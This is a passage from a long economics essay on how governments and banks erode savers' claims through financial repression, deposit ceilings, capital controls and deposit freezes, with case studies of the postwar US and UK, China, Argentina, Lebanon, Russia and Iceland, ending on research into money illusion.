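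Borrowers gain more reliably, at least where interest rates are fixed. *The Fisher Channel According to HANK* (Pallotti, 2024) reports that more than 95% of American mortgages in 2021 had a rate fixed for the whole loan. In records from about 430,000 American households, those with larger fixed-rate mortgages increased their spending more during and after the inflation surge, although they may not have fully understood that inflation was shrinking the real value of their debt. In Spain, where many young families have variable-rate mortgages, higher interest payments offset part of this gain.

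Homes are a less certain hedge. In data from the euro area inflation surge, Pallotti and colleagues estimate that ten percentage points of surprise inflation lowered house prices by about 1.4%, while Cicek and colleagues found large gains on homes in a few countries. A house that rises only as fast as other prices leaves its owner no richer, so for most homeowners the gain comes from inflation shrinking the real value of their mortgage debt. Retirees who have paid off their mortgages miss this gain, and they are also the most likely to live on deposits and bonds.

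## Holding savers at interest rates below inflation

A retiree who lives on deposits loses little to inflation if interest rates rise along with prices. Under financial repression, the government keeps interest rates from rising enough. The economists Ronald McKinnon and Edward Shaw introduced the term in separate 1973 books about developing countries. They argued that artificially low rates discouraged saving and let officials decide who received credit. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2011) showed that rich countries had used much the same policies for decades after the Second World War.

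### Ceilings and captive buyers

The simplest tool is a legal limit on the interest banks may pay. In the United States, Regulation Q banned interest on accounts that customers could empty at any time and capped the rate on savings accounts. At first it did not cover thrifts, which were specialised savings institutions, and by the early 1960s they were paying savers more than banks were allowed to. Regulators extended the ceiling to thrifts in 1966.

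A government can also cap what it pays on its own debt. From April 1942, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stood ready to buy Treasury securities at prices that kept yields at 0.375% on 90-day bills and no more than 2.5% on the longest bonds. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury ended this peg in March 1951 in an agreement known as the Accord. Inflation averaged 7.1% a year over the peg's last five fiscal years, so even bondholders earning 2.5% lost an average of more than 4% of their purchasing power a year.

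Savers facing a ceiling on interest rates will look for better returns elsewhere, so governments that impose one usually close off the alternatives. Many stopped people from moving money abroad. The United States banned private holdings of gold coins and bullion from 1933 until the end of 1974. In January 1946 the Federal Reserve banned brokers from lending customers money to buy shares. Governments also commonly taxed share trading and required pension funds to hold government bonds.

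Reserve requirements work less visibly. Suppose that for every 100 in deposits, a bank must keep 20 at the central bank, which pays no interest. If the bank lends the other 80 at 5%, it earns 4, so it could not pay depositors more than 4% even with no costs or profit. The central bank can invest the 20 in government bonds.

States can also influence banks directly, by owning them, as in India and China, or by pressuring them. In September 1966 the Federal Reserve asked its member banks to restrain their lending to businesses. It warned that banks that ignored the request could not count on borrowing from it to support the extra loans.

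In 1951, the Treasury similarly offered to exchange some of its 2.5% bonds, which investors could sell at any time, for 2.75% bonds that ran for 29 and a half years and had no resale market. William McChesney Martin, a senior Treasury official, told the Federal Reserve that this was "an attempt to lock up as much as possible of these longer-term issues".

### Why foresight does not protect savers

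Unlike surprise inflation, financial repression works even when savers expect the inflation. If a saver expects 5% inflation and the law caps the deposit rate at 3%, the saver knows the deposit will lose 1.9% of its purchasing power. The deposit is still the best choice if the government has blocked all better options, because cash would lose 4.8%.

In a 2014 draft of their paper, Reinhart and Sbrancia split the state's gain from low rates into two parts. As fractions of the real debt at the start of the year, they are:

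repression = (market rate − actual rate) / (1 + expected inflation)

surprise = (1 + expected real rate) × (inflation − expected inflation) / (1 + inflation)

If the market interest rate is 7.1%, the ceiling is 3% and inflation is 5%, as everyone expected, the government saves 3.9% of the debt, all of it through financial repression. If inflation unexpectedly reaches 8% instead, the unexpected inflation saves the government another 2.7%.

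The ceiling therefore lets a government reduce a large debt with moderate inflation. Suppose a government owes 80% of GDP at a real interest rate of −4%. The real value of the debt falls by 3.2% of GDP a year (80% × 4%) before the government repays anything. If savers could have earned a real 2% in a free market, the ceiling lowers their return by six percentage points and saves the government 4.8% of GDP a year. If the real market rate would have been −1%, the saving is only 2.4% of GDP. The estimate depends heavily on the market rate, which nobody can observe while the ceiling is in force.

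Financial repression is also easier politically than an ordinary tax. A legislature has to vote openly on an income tax, but savers lose money through banking rules and inflation, which few voters connect with the government's budget.

### The liquidation of war debts

To measure how much governments saved in this way, Reinhart and Sbrancia used old government publications to reconstruct the debts of ten countries, mostly for 1945–1980. For each year, they averaged the interest rates on all of a government's outstanding securities and loans, giving more weight to larger debts, and adjusted the result for inflation. They called a year a "liquidation year" if this real rate was below zero. To calculate the government's savings that year, they multiplied the size of the negative rate by its domestic debt.

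These are the results for seven of the ten countries in the November 2011 version:

| Country | Liquidation years | Average real rate in those years | Government's saving, as a share of GDP | Government's saving, as a share of tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | −3.5% | 2.3% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 60% | −3.5% | 3.0% | 19% |
| Australia | 53% | −4.6% | 3.3% | 13% |
| Italy | 49% | −6.0% | 1.6% | 25% |
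| South Africa | 47% | −3.0% | 1.3% | 8% |
| India | 53% | −5.4% | 1.5% | 27% |
| Argentina | 92% | −21.4% | 3.1% | 38% |

Argentina's government saved about as much as Britain's relative to GDP, even though its creditors lost six times as large a share of what they had lent. This was because Argentina's domestic debt had shrunk, leaving less for inflation to erode. By the early 1980s, more than half of its public debt was foreign. The government could not inflate that debt away and defaulted on it in 1982.

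A wider sample of advanced economies shows a similar pattern. Real rates on treasury bills (short-term government debt) were negative in 47% of the observations for 1945–1980, but in only about 10% of those for 1981–2009. Bank depositors did worse than holders of treasury bills in the earlier period, earning negative real rates 59% of the time.

Britain had reduced a debt of this size once before, after the Napoleonic Wars, when it took more than 40 years to bring the debt down from about 260% of GDP to around 100%. After 1947, when the debt was 238% of GDP, a comparable reduction took 20 years. The economy grew by about 2.5% a year in both periods, so faster growth cannot explain the difference.

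The savings in the table appear to be averages for liquidation years only, which is how the 2014 draft describes its own version of the measure. Reinhart and Sbrancia wrote in 2011 that savings of 2–3% of GDP a year would add up to 20–30% in a decade, but this would happen only if real rates stayed negative for all ten years.

The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In March 2011, Reinhart and Sbrancia put the saving in the United States and the United Kingdom at 3–4% of GDP a year. By November their estimate was 2–3%, probably because they had revised their data, since both figures count savings from negative real rates. Their 2015 article, which added France and Japan, gives a range of about 1–5% for twelve countries.

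The 2015 range measures something different from the earlier figures, so it does not correct them. The 2011 versions estimated how much purchasing power creditors lost in years when the real interest rate was below zero. The later method estimates how much less the government paid, over all years, than it would have paid at an assumed market rate. For the United States, the 2014 draft gives an average saving of 1.0% of GDP a year if the real market rate was 1%, and 2.1% if it was 3%.

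The later method also addresses an objection from the economist Alan Taylor, whose comments appeared alongside the November 2011 version by Reinhart and Sbrancia. He pointed out that counting only the years with negative rates leaves out years when inflation was unusually low and creditors did better than they expected. The later method averages over all years, so creditors' gains in those years offset their losses in others.

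### America's wartime debt

US public debt fell from 106% of GDP in 1946 to 23% in 1974. Many economists say the country grew out of its debt because GDP growth exceeded the interest rate. *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?* (Acalin and Ball, 2023) tested this explanation by recalculating the debt without two other factors that helped reduce it: primary surpluses (government revenue minus non-interest spending) and the distortion of real interest rates by the peg and surprise inflation.

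| Scenario | Debt in 1974, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| What happened | 23% |
| No primary surpluses or deficits | 40% |
| Undistorted interest rates | 51% |
| Both changes | 74% |

The economy's growth therefore explains only 32 points of the 83-point fall. Distorted interest rates alone explain 28, surpluses alone explain 17, and the remaining 6 come from the two acting together. Much of the interest-rate effect came early. In 1947 the average real rate on the debt was 13 percentage points below Acalin and Ball's undistorted rate.

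For bonds that the government sold during the peg, the paper assumes that investors would otherwise have earned the same expected real return as on similar bonds sold in 1952–1961, which ranged from 1.7% on one-year debt to 2.7% on 30-year bonds. For later bonds, it removes only the effect of surprise inflation. It leaves out Regulation Q and similar rules because it has no measure of how far they lowered the government's own interest rate.

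Acalin and Ball's results support the idea that creditors paid for a large part of the debt reduction, but do not show how much of the creditors' loss came from repression. The 28 points include the effect of surprise inflation, which Acalin and Ball could not separate from the effect of the peg, partly because nobody surveyed long-term inflation expectations in the 1940s.

Reinhart and Sbrancia thought surprise inflation mattered less than repression, since it occurred in only about a quarter of the liquidation years in the 2011 sample. But they counted inflation as a surprise only if it was more than two standard deviations above its average over the previous ten years. Smaller mistakes did not count, even if people made them every year. The 2014 draft estimated expected inflation with equations in which the errors cancel out over the whole period, so it could not show people underestimating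 inflation for decades.

Acalin and Ball's surveys show that inflation was persistently higher than forecasters had expected in the 1960s and 1970s. Surprise inflation therefore had a much larger role in the losses of those decades, while repression better explains the losses of the 1940s, when the peg was in force. Reinhart and Sbrancia also give surprise inflation more weight in the 1970s. Taylor doubts that governments were trying to inflate away their debts in that decade, because their debts were near record lows when it began.

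A government can also spend what it takes from savers. Ignazio Visco of the Bank of Italy, the paper's other commentator, argued that the negative real rates of the 1970s did not stop Italy from building up a huge debt. The country ran primary deficits of about 4.5% of GDP between 1972 and 1982. He calculated that if these deficits had been 1.5%, Italy's debt would have followed the same path without savers losing anything to negative rates.

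### Low rates without repression

Savers may accept a negative real return even if nobody forces them to. If many people want to save and few businesses want to borrow, lenders have to compete and interest rates fall. Fear can also lower rates. Taylor compares a negative return on a safe bond to the fee for a safe deposit box. He suggests that memories of the Depression and the war may have made investors unusually eager for safety in the 1940s and 1950s, and that oil shocks and terrorism did the same in the 1970s. Real rates were also often negative after the 2008 financial crisis, and he thought frightened investors were the main reason.

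The objection is strong for particular years, but plentiful saving is unlikely to explain low real rates over the whole period from 1945 to 1980. Economies were growing quickly, which should have made businesses more eager to borrow and pushed real rates up. Instead, real rates were lower than in the following decades, when growth was slower. Reinhart and Sbrancia take this as a sign that rules kept savers away from better investments.

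Comparing the government's borrowing costs with those of safe companies offers a more direct test. Plentiful saving lowers both, while rules that favour the government should lower its costs relative to theirs. Payne (2024), in *Discussion of “Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?”*, proposed recalculating the American debt at private borrowers' rates. He considered rates from 1952–1961 a weak guide to what the market would have charged during the peg, because the government's budget was so different in the two periods. He also expected Acalin and Ball's method to understate the effect of distorted rates.

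A gap between corporate and government yields does not prove repression. Investors may pay extra for government bonds because they are easy to sell or use as collateral. Repression that holds down companies' borrowing costs along with the government's may also not show up in the gap.

A government cannot cap what foreign lenders charge, so the interest rates on its foreign loans can help show what it would pay at home without caps. Economists have compared foreign and domestic rates in this way for developing countries in the 1970s and 1980s, adjusting for expected changes in exchange rates. The method does not work for most of 1945–1980, when capital controls were widespread and many governments had no foreign debt.

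The best evidence on deposit ceilings is whether they are binding. If saving is so plentiful that banks don't need to compete for it, most will pay less than the legal maximum, and removing the ceiling will change little. If the ceiling is holding rates down, banks will bunch at the maximum and money will move to any institution that can pay more. The higher rates at American thrifts before 1966 fit the second pattern.

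This test also helps assess Taylor's suggestion that deposit rates were low after the war because banks faced little competition. Banks with that much market power would often choose to pay less than the law allowed. Both explanations may be partly true, since governments also restricted who could open a bank.

Another test is whether real interest rates rose after the rules ended. Among advanced economies, the average real rate on treasury bills rose from −1.6% in 1945–1980 to 3.0% in 1981–2007. But central banks were also raising rates in the early 1980s to bring down inflation, so this comparison alone does not show that the rules had held rates down. Countries lifted their ceilings at different times, including Canada in 1967, New Zealand in 1984 and Thailand around 1990. Comparing each country with others that still had ceilings would separate the effect of the rules from worldwide changes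 in saving much better than the averages do.

### Deposit ceilings in China

In China, depositors' losses went largely to banks and companies. The central bank, the People's Bank of China, capped deposit rates until October 2015. In February 2008, the cap on one-year deposits was 4.14%, while consumer prices were 8.7% higher than a year earlier. At those rates, a family with 100,000 yuan in a one-year deposit would have lost about 4,200 yuan of purchasing power over the year.

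The standard rate on a one-year loan was 7.47%, so many borrowers were also paying less than inflation. State-owned companies received much of the lending. The banks, mostly state-owned, kept the difference between the deposit and loan rates. Until 2013, a minimum lending rate stopped them from eliminating that difference by undercutting each other on loans.

It is hard to tell how much financial repression lowered interest rates in China, because the country was saving about half of its national income and rates might have been low even without a ceiling. But when the central bank first let banks pay up to 1.1 times the standard deposit rate, in June 2012, many smaller banks immediately raised their rates to the new maximum. This strongly suggests that the old ceiling had held deposit rates below the free-market level.

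This was expropriation without seizure by the three-question test, because borrowers and state banks gained, the state set the rate, and households could not easily move their savings abroad. The households in Cirelli and Olafsson's study ignored a better rate, whereas no bank in China was allowed to offer depositors one. Some depositors bought apartments or riskier investment products instead, but these were poor substitutes for families that needed a safe deposit.

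There is an economic case for mild repression. Reinhart and Sbrancia describe a 2001 model by Bai and colleagues, who argue that mild repression can be more efficient than raising all revenue from income tax in a country that taxes some incomes much more heavily than others. Reinhart and Sbrancia also note that severe banking crises were rare between 1945 and 1980. Taylor adds that many economies grew fast in those years, though he does not claim that low interest rates were the reason. None of this settles who should pay. A ceiling on deposit rates takes the same percentage from a family's emergency savings as from a millionaire's account, and the millionaire usually has more alternatives.

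### Captive buyers since 2008

Governments have often reduced their debts through unorthodox methods such as financial repression, inflation and restructuring. *Dealing with Debt* examined 70 large and lasting reductions in public debt across 22 advanced economies between 1800 and 2014, and found that governments had relied on these methods far more than many observers remember.

After the financial crisis, several European governments again found buyers for their bonds among institutions they could control. Spain's social security reserve fund had half its money in Spanish government bonds in 2007 and 97.5% in 2012. A 2010 French law turned a diversified pension reserve of €37 billion into a large holder of short-term French government bonds. Spain also discouraged banks from competing for savers. From April 2010, banks had to pay double contributions to the deposit insurance fund if the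 finance ministry considered their deposit rates too high.

Rules that make banks hold government bonds are harder to judge, because a bank needs assets that it can sell quickly in a crisis. Taylor argued that many of the new rules were sensible regulation, and that calling them repression could make good policy sound sinister. One test is whether a rule accepts any asset of similar safety or favors the government's own debt. The European Union's 2013 bank rules treated government bonds in a country's own currency as free of risk, which is difficult to justify on safety grounds alone, since Greece had defaulted on its bonds shortly before.

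The evidence from 2025 is mixed. At year-end, the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the short-term interest rate it controls, was roughly one percentage point above American inflation. The European Central Bank's policy rate was close to euro area inflation. The Bank of Japan's was 0.75%, more than a point below Japanese inflation, so savers there were losing purchasing power much as Americans had in the 1940s. But Japanese savers were free to buy foreign bonds or shares, so their losses do not meet the third part of the test.

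Britain moved towards directing pension money, though not into government debt. In May 2025, 17 large pension providers pledged to put at least 10% of their main workplace funds into private companies, infrastructure and similar assets by 2030, with at least half of that in Britain. The pledge was voluntary, but the next month the government introduced a pensions bill that included a power to make such investments compulsory. Savers lose nothing if the investments pay a fair return, but a government with this power might use it for projects that cannot attract money on their own merits.

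Stablecoins are the clearest new source of captive demand for government debt. They are digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, requires issuers to back their tokens with cash, bank deposits, Treasury securities that mature within 93 days, or a few closely related assets. It also bans issuers from paying interest to token holders.

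The ban on interest resembles Regulation Q. If treasury bills pay 4%, an issuer can earn $40 a year on the $1,000 behind a customer's tokens, while the customer receives nothing from the issuer and inflation reduces what the $1,000 can buy. The government gains another group of buyers for its debt, which may slightly lower the interest it pays. For now, however, American customers who want interest can exchange their tokens for dollars and buy treasury bills themselves.

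## Capital controls and deposits that cannot leave

Americans who hold stablecoins can still move their money to something better. Capital controls remove that kind of choice, even if they take nothing themselves. A saver with a frozen deposit keeps the same balance but can no longer avoid what the government or the bank does next, such as devaluing the currency or forcing a conversion.

The ability to leave also protects savers who never use it. If depositors can easily switch to dollars, banks have to pay enough interest to keep their deposits, and a government that plans to let the currency fall risks losing its reserves first. Once depositors cannot switch, both pressures become much weaker.

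### The discount on trapped money

The harm doesn't appear on a bank statement, so it is better to measure what the owner could get for the claim in cash or abroad:

discount = 1 − (value received in usable money / official value of the claim)

If a depositor with $100,000 in a frozen account can find someone to pay $30,000 in banknotes for it, the discount is 70%.

Frozen deposits are often not openly traded, but share prices can be used to estimate their value. Auguste, Dominguez and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-border trading as a mechanism for implicit capital flight*, studied a legal gap in Argentina's controls of December 2001. Depositors could not send money abroad, but they could use frozen deposits to buy Argentine shares. Some of these shares also traded in New York as American depositary receipts (ADRs), each representing a fixed number of local shares. A depositor could buy the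 shares in Buenos Aires, convert them into ADRs, sell those in New York and leave the dollars there.

Suppose a peso is officially worth a dollar, a share costs 10 pesos, and ten shares make one ADR, which sells for $70. A depositor with 10,000 frozen pesos can buy 1,000 shares and sell them as 100 ADRs for $7,000, a 30% discount from the pesos' official value of $10,000. At their peak, discounts on some Argentine and Venezuelan ADRs exceeded 50%.

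Demand for this escape route pushed up share prices while the economy was collapsing. A week after the freeze, Argentine shares with ADRs had risen about 14% in Buenos Aires and other shares about 9%, while the ADRs themselves had fallen slightly in New York. *The Price of Inconvertible Deposits* (Levy Yeyati, Schmukler and Van Horen) interprets the boom as the price depositors were willing to pay to get their money out of the banks.

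The controls account for only part of the discount. Just before the January 2002 devaluation, ADR prices implied that investors expected the peso to lose 40–45% of its value. Auguste and colleagues estimate that getting around the controls was worth about 3% on average, and just under 6% at most. Depositors were mainly paying to escape the devaluation, which they could have done almost for free a few weeks earlier.

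A small ADR discount does not prove that a control is harmless. In 1999, ADR discounts were close to zero in most of the countries compared, however strict their formal rules were. The controls may have been easy to avoid, or few investors may have wanted to leave that year.

### Argentina, 2001–2002

Argentina fixed the peso at one dollar in 1991 and encouraged people to use dollars within the country. By 2001, more than 80% of time deposits, which savers commit for a set period, were in dollars, according to *International Borrowing and Macroeconomic Performance in Argentina* (Dominguez and Tesar, 2005). These deposits seemed to protect savers from a devaluation. But the banks had lent the dollars to the government and to Argentine companies and households, many of which earned pesos and could not repay if the peso fell.

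Depositors in Argentina withdrew more than $3.6 billion, or 6% of all deposits, in the last three days of November 2001, according to the IMF's *Lessons from the Crisis in Argentina* (2003). On December 1 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week from each account. People reportedly opened about 500,000 new accounts in two days, so the government applied the limit to each person instead.

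In January 2002 the government ended the fixed exchange rate and froze time deposits. In February it converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.4 pesos per dollar and linked the new balances to inflation. This is what a $10,000 deposit, converted into 14,000 pesos, was worth at market rates before any inflation adjustment:

| Date in 2002 | Pesos per dollar | Value of the deposit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
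| February 11 | 1.8 | $7,800 | 22% |
| March 25 | 4.0 | $3,500 | 65% |
| From May | about 3.6 | $3,900 | 61% |

The rate for May onwards comes from the French research centre CEPII. Prices rose by around 40% that year, so the inflation link would have raised the balance to at most 19,600 pesos. At 3.6 pesos per dollar, that would have been worth about $5,400, still a loss of 46%.

This depositor, however, came out ahead when measured by purchasing power. Before the crisis, $10,000 bought 10,000 pesos' worth of Argentine goods. Afterwards, the balance could buy almost 40% more once the bank released it. Chief Justice Hughes might have found no damage, as in Perry's case. But savers had chosen dollar deposits so that they would still have dollars if the peso collapsed. A neighbour who had kept $10,000 in cash could exchange it for 36,000 pesos.

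Many borrowers gained what depositors lost. The government converted private bank loans at one peso per dollar, so a company that had owed $1 million now owed 1 million pesos, or about $280,000. If the bank had funded that loan with $1 million of deposits, it now owed those depositors 1.4 million pesos. The government promised banks about $9 billion in bonds to cover such gaps, passing part of the cost to taxpayers.

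The government also converted its own dollar debts governed by Argentine law into pesos. To that extent, the conversion meets all three parts of the test for expropriation without seizure, because the state gained, set the rate and had already stopped people from moving their money out. The private borrowers' gain was closer to a windfall, though companies with large dollar debts had a strong incentive to lobby for the conversion.

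Some depositors won court orders that made banks pay them at the market rate. These payments drained the banks, so in April 2002 Congress passed a law that kept the money in escrow until each case ended. An appeals court ruled against the law in June. In July the government issued a decree suspending court-ordered withdrawals for 120 business days, and a judge declared it partly unconstitutional the next day.

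The Supreme Court upheld the conversion in 2004. By then, inflation adjustments and interest had raised the amount due to 2.14 pesos for each dollar deposited, still 28% less than a dollar was worth, according to Notife's *LA CORTE AVALÓ LA PESIFICACIÓN DE LOS DEPÓSITOS*. The court's president took no part in the decision because he was one of the savers affected.

In December 2006 the court upheld the conversion again but ordered banks to pay 3.08 pesos, then worth about one dollar, for each dollar, according to *Pesificación* (2006). Savers who had already received some of their money could claim only the rest. A later ruling reported by Comercio y Justicia gives the example of a depositor who could still claim 60%.

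Savers who waited five years therefore recovered roughly the number of dollars they had deposited. The same money would have grown by 16% elsewhere at 3% interest. Savers who needed money in 2002 and sold or exchanged their claims at that year's prices probably lost the most.

### Lebanon since 2019

Lebanese banks attracted dollars for years by paying high interest, and lent much of the money to the central bank. The central bank used it to finance the government and to keep the Lebanese pound at about 1,500 to the dollar. When mass protests began in October 2019, the banks closed for two weeks. They reopened with limits on dollar withdrawals and transfers abroad, although parliament had passed no law authorizing them. Banks applied the limits unevenly, and well-connected customers reportedly got large sums out.

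From 2020 the central bank let depositors withdraw dollars as pounds, at special rates far below the market rate. The table shows roughly what they received for each dollar in their accounts:

| Period | Pounds per dollar withdrawn | Worth at the start | Worth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 to December 2021 | 3,900 | 49 cents | 16 cents |
| December 2021 to January 2023 | 8,000 | 32 cents | 13 cents |
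| February to December 2023 | 15,000 | 25 cents | 17 cents |

These values are based on market rates of about 8,000 pounds per dollar in mid-2020, 25,000 in December 2021, 60,000 in early 2023 and 89,500 at the end of that year. Each time the central bank raised its rate, the pound soon fell enough to cancel the gain. The Lebanese called the trapped deposits "lollars", and by 2023 brokers were paying less than 20 cents on the dollar for cheques drawn on them.

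Withdrawals at these rates reduced the banks' debts by more than the banks paid out. In late 2021 a depositor who took out $1,000 received pounds worth about $156, and the bank removed the full $1,000 from its debts. Some borrowers also gained, because they could buy trapped dollars cheaply and use them to repay loans at face value.

The banks could fairly reply that even a fair system could not have paid every depositor in full. The central bank had already spent most of the missing money, and the government defaulted on its foreign-currency bonds in March 2020. But the withdrawal rules made depositors bear losses before anyone had decided how much the banks' shareholders should lose. To that extent, Lebanon meets the three-question test, because the banks and the central bank reduced their debts on terms they had set themselves, while most depositors could not leave.

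More recent rules let eligible depositors withdraw a limited amount of actual dollars each month. The central bank's governor, Karim Souaid, expected these payments to total $8.1 billion by the end of 2026, according to Libnanews' *Lebanon-IMF* (2026). The main programme began in mid-2021, so the payments would average about $1.5 billion a year. The government estimated in 2022 that the financial system had lost $70 billion, and returning that much at the same pace would take almost 50 years.

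A proposed law, often called the gap law, would divide the losses among the state, the central bank, the banks and their creditors. The version the cabinet approved in December 2025 promised each depositor up to $100,000 over four years and long-term securities for the rest. The value of those securities would depend on the interest they paid and on whether anyone trusted the issuer. A promise of $200,000 in 15 years, without interest, is worth about $63,000 today to someone who could earn 8% elsewhere.

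Parliament passed related changes to its bank resolution law in August 2026, which the IMF welcomed as a major step (Gulf Times, *IMF welcomes Lebanon bank law changes as 'major step'*, 2026). The gap law has moved more slowly, and parliament's finance committee had not begun debating it by the end of September (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غورغييفا تضع «قانون الفجوة» على طريق برنامج جديد للبنان*, 2026). Souaid had reportedly said adoption could take up to eight months (Libnanews, *Bank deposits*, 2026). In early November the law still had no guaranteed timetable and might have to wait until 2027 (Libnanews, *Déposants*, 2026).

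The dispute is mostly about who should lose first. The IMF wants shareholders and lower-ranking creditors to bear losses before depositors do, and opposes a state contribution so large that the public debt becomes unsustainable again. Parliament's speaker, Nabih Berry, insists that the law guarantee all deposits, but a guarantee without money behind it would leave savers with the same claims they cannot spend now. Souaid doesn't want to promise depositors money that the institutions cannot pay.

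### Russia's restricted accounts

Russia's controls mainly affect foreign investors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Russia responded by directing dividends and interest owed to investors from "unfriendly" countries into rouble accounts called type C accounts. The investors own the securities and the money in the accounts. They can use the money for a few purposes inside Russia, such as paying taxes or buying government bonds, but need permission to take it out.

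Russia also told its companies to end most of their depositary receipt programmes abroad, so there is no equivalent of the Argentine ADR price for calculating a discount. In 2022, several Western funds wrote down their Russian shares to zero or close to it, though they still legally owned them. These were accountants' estimates made when nobody could trade, so they may overstate the eventual loss.

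From October 2024, Western owners who wanted to leave Russia generally had to sell whole businesses for at least 60% less than the appraised value, and a payment of 35% of the appraised value had to go to the Russian budget. The seller of a business appraised at 100 million could receive at most 40 million, and would keep at most 5 million if the payment came out of the seller's proceeds. These terms easily meet the three-question test, though some owners might have accepted them rather than stay.

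The restricted accounts are harder to classify. Russia set the terms and the investors cannot leave, but the money is still in their names, and Russia could release it as part of a peace settlement. So far, Russia has gained support for the rouble and something to bargain with, while the investors have lost the use of their income. The longer the restrictions last, the harder it is to distinguish that loss from losing the money itself.

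Russian savers face a similar problem in reverse. European sanctions left many small investors unable to sell foreign securities held through Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and brokers. They too kept legal title. Whether either side's measures were justified is a separate question from who bears the loss.

### Iceland and the IMF's conditions

The best argument for a freeze is that a bank run is also unfair. Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors 1,000 each but can raise only 60,000. Without a freeze, the first 60 people in the queue are repaid in full and the other 40 get nothing. With a freeze, all 100 could get 600 each. A bank that is sound but short of cash might even repay everyone in full if it had time to collect its loans.

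Iceland came fairly close to this ideal for its own depositors. When its three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, the government moved domestic deposits into new banks, where people could keep using them in krónur, and gave depositors priority over bondholders in claims on the old banks. In November, with the IMF's support, it stopped most investors from exchanging krónur for foreign currency. The króna had already lost around half its value that year, and a rush to sell Icelandic bonds could have pushed it much lower.

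Since 2012, the IMF's general position has been that a country may limit outflows when a crisis is under way or imminent, but should do so temporarily and as part of a wider plan to fix the underlying problem. It also prefers rules that don't discriminate between residents and foreigners. The IMF concluded that Argentina's controls, deposit freeze and unequal conversion of deposits and loans had made the country's crisis worse and harder to resolve.

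Iceland's controls lasted until March 2017, far longer than an emergency measure should, and they transferred some wealth. In a 2016 auction, the central bank offered foreign investors with trapped krónur one euro for every 190 krónur, when the ordinary rate was about 139, so those who accepted received about 27% fewer euros. Investors who refused had to keep their money in restricted accounts, but the next year the central bank offered them a euro for every 137.5 krónur.

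The creditors of the three failed banks also gave the state assets worth more than 300 billion krónur in return for permission to take the rest abroad. The alternative was a tax of 39%. By the three-question test, both arrangements were at least partly expropriation without seizure. Consent counts for little here because the state had made refusal so unattractive. It matters somewhat that many of the creditors were funds that had bought their claims cheaply after the collapse and still made a profit.

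Icelanders also lost something, because their pension funds could make few new investments abroad for most of the period and had to put much of their members' money into a small domestic market. But the state did not convert people's deposits at an artificial rate or pay them a fraction of their balance, as happened in Argentina and Lebanon.

### When a temporary freeze becomes a transfer

A short freeze costs most depositors little if they get the same claim back with interest. If the money earns nothing, the loss grows with time. A saver who could have earned 5% a year elsewhere loses about 2% from a six-month freeze and 32% from an eight-year one (1 − 1 / 1.05^8). The savers in *Ališić* waited more than 16 years.

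A bank that has really lost the money cannot return to normal, so the fair comparison is with what depositors would get in an orderly liquidation. In *توزيع الخسائر بلا معايير لبنان*, an article on a Lebanese political party's website, Salameh applies an international standard that no creditor should be worse off than in a liquidation under ordinary bankruptcy law. He objects that Lebanon's draft gap law sets no clear, binding order in which shareholders, other creditors and depositors must bear losses. If liquidation would pay depositors 60 cents on the dollar, a rescue that pays them 40 transfers the other 20 cents to someone else.

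The same standard can be used to defend some depositor losses, since a large depositor in a failed bank can lose heavily without being expropriated. In Cyprus in 2013, the authorities converted part of the large deposits at the Bank of Cyprus into shares in the bank. Many depositors sued, but Salameh notes that the European courts rejected most of their claims.

It is hard to tell at the start whether a deposit freeze will become a transfer of wealth from depositors. Argentina's government called its December 2001 restrictions temporary, then converted dollar deposits into pesos two months later. Depositors can learn more from three warning signs than from such announcements: frozen money earns less than the market rate of interest, the bank's shareholders have not lost their investment, and some customers can still send money abroad. All three appeared in Lebanon within months.

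## Why governments and controllers erode claims instead of confiscating them

In December 2001 Argentina's government could have taken a fixed fraction of every dollar deposit. Instead it froze the accounts, then changed the currency in which banks owed the money. Bulgarian controllers didn't strike small shareholders off the register either. They issued themselves cheap shares. The usual explanation for choices like these is that erosion has six advantages over confiscation:

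1. Owners are slower to notice it.
2. Those who notice find it harder to say who is responsible.
3. The loss falls on so many people that few have a reason to fight it.
4. It costs little to carry out.
5. Courts rarely order compensation.
6. It scares off fewer future investors.

Erosion can become common because it meets less resistance than the alternatives, even if nobody planned the loss. The British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) that governments in the First World War printed money because they were unable or "too timid" to raise enough from taxes and loans.

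The gold clause cases and the Delaware rulings support the claim about courts, although the award to CMS shows that a specific promise can make erosion expensive. The other five claims are less certain.

### Noticing the loss

In a passage reprinted in *Inflation and Deflation*, Keynes attributed to Lenin the idea that governments can use inflation to "confiscate, secretly and unobserved, an important part of the wealth of their citizens". Keynes thought citizens trusted legal money so deeply that they expected it to regain some of its value one day. But once only the rich could afford essential goods, he expected everyone to see that the money was worthless.

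In *Money illusion* (1997), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky and the economist Peter Diamond looked for the mental habit behind this trust. Money illusion is the tendency to think about sums of money without adjusting for inflation. The researchers questioned people at Newark airport and in two New Jersey shopping malls, and students at Princeton University.

Researchers described two women with the same starting salary. The first got a 2% raise when there was no inflation, and the second got a 5% raise when inflation was 4%, so the first was about one percentage point better off. Asked who was doing better "in economic terms", 71% of people correctly chose the first. But when other people were asked who was happier, 64% chose the second, whose raise was bigger but bought less.

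Another question was about three men who each bought a house and sold it a year later. Adam sold his for 23% less than he had paid, but all prices had fallen by 25%, so he gained about 2% in purchasing power. Ben sold his for 1% less while prices stayed the same. Carl sold his for 23% more, but prices had risen by 25%, so he lost about 2% in purchasing power. Carl made the worst deal of the three, but 48% of people ranked it the best, and only 37% chose Adam's.

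In *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?*, Mees and Franses (2011) asked students and technology workers in Beijing the same questions, and 64% correctly ranked the seller in Adam's position first. Most of the students came from economics departments, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study used a representative sample.

People may also be more careful when they are rewarded for right answers. In *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, Petersen and Winn (2014) ran a pricing experiment with real payoffs. They found no evidence that anyone preferred a larger nominal sum to one that was worth more. Participants used nominal sums only as a shortcut for choosing among prices that were equally good in real terms. The surveys therefore show that people can easily misjudge a loss, but not that they will keep doing so when their own money is at stake.

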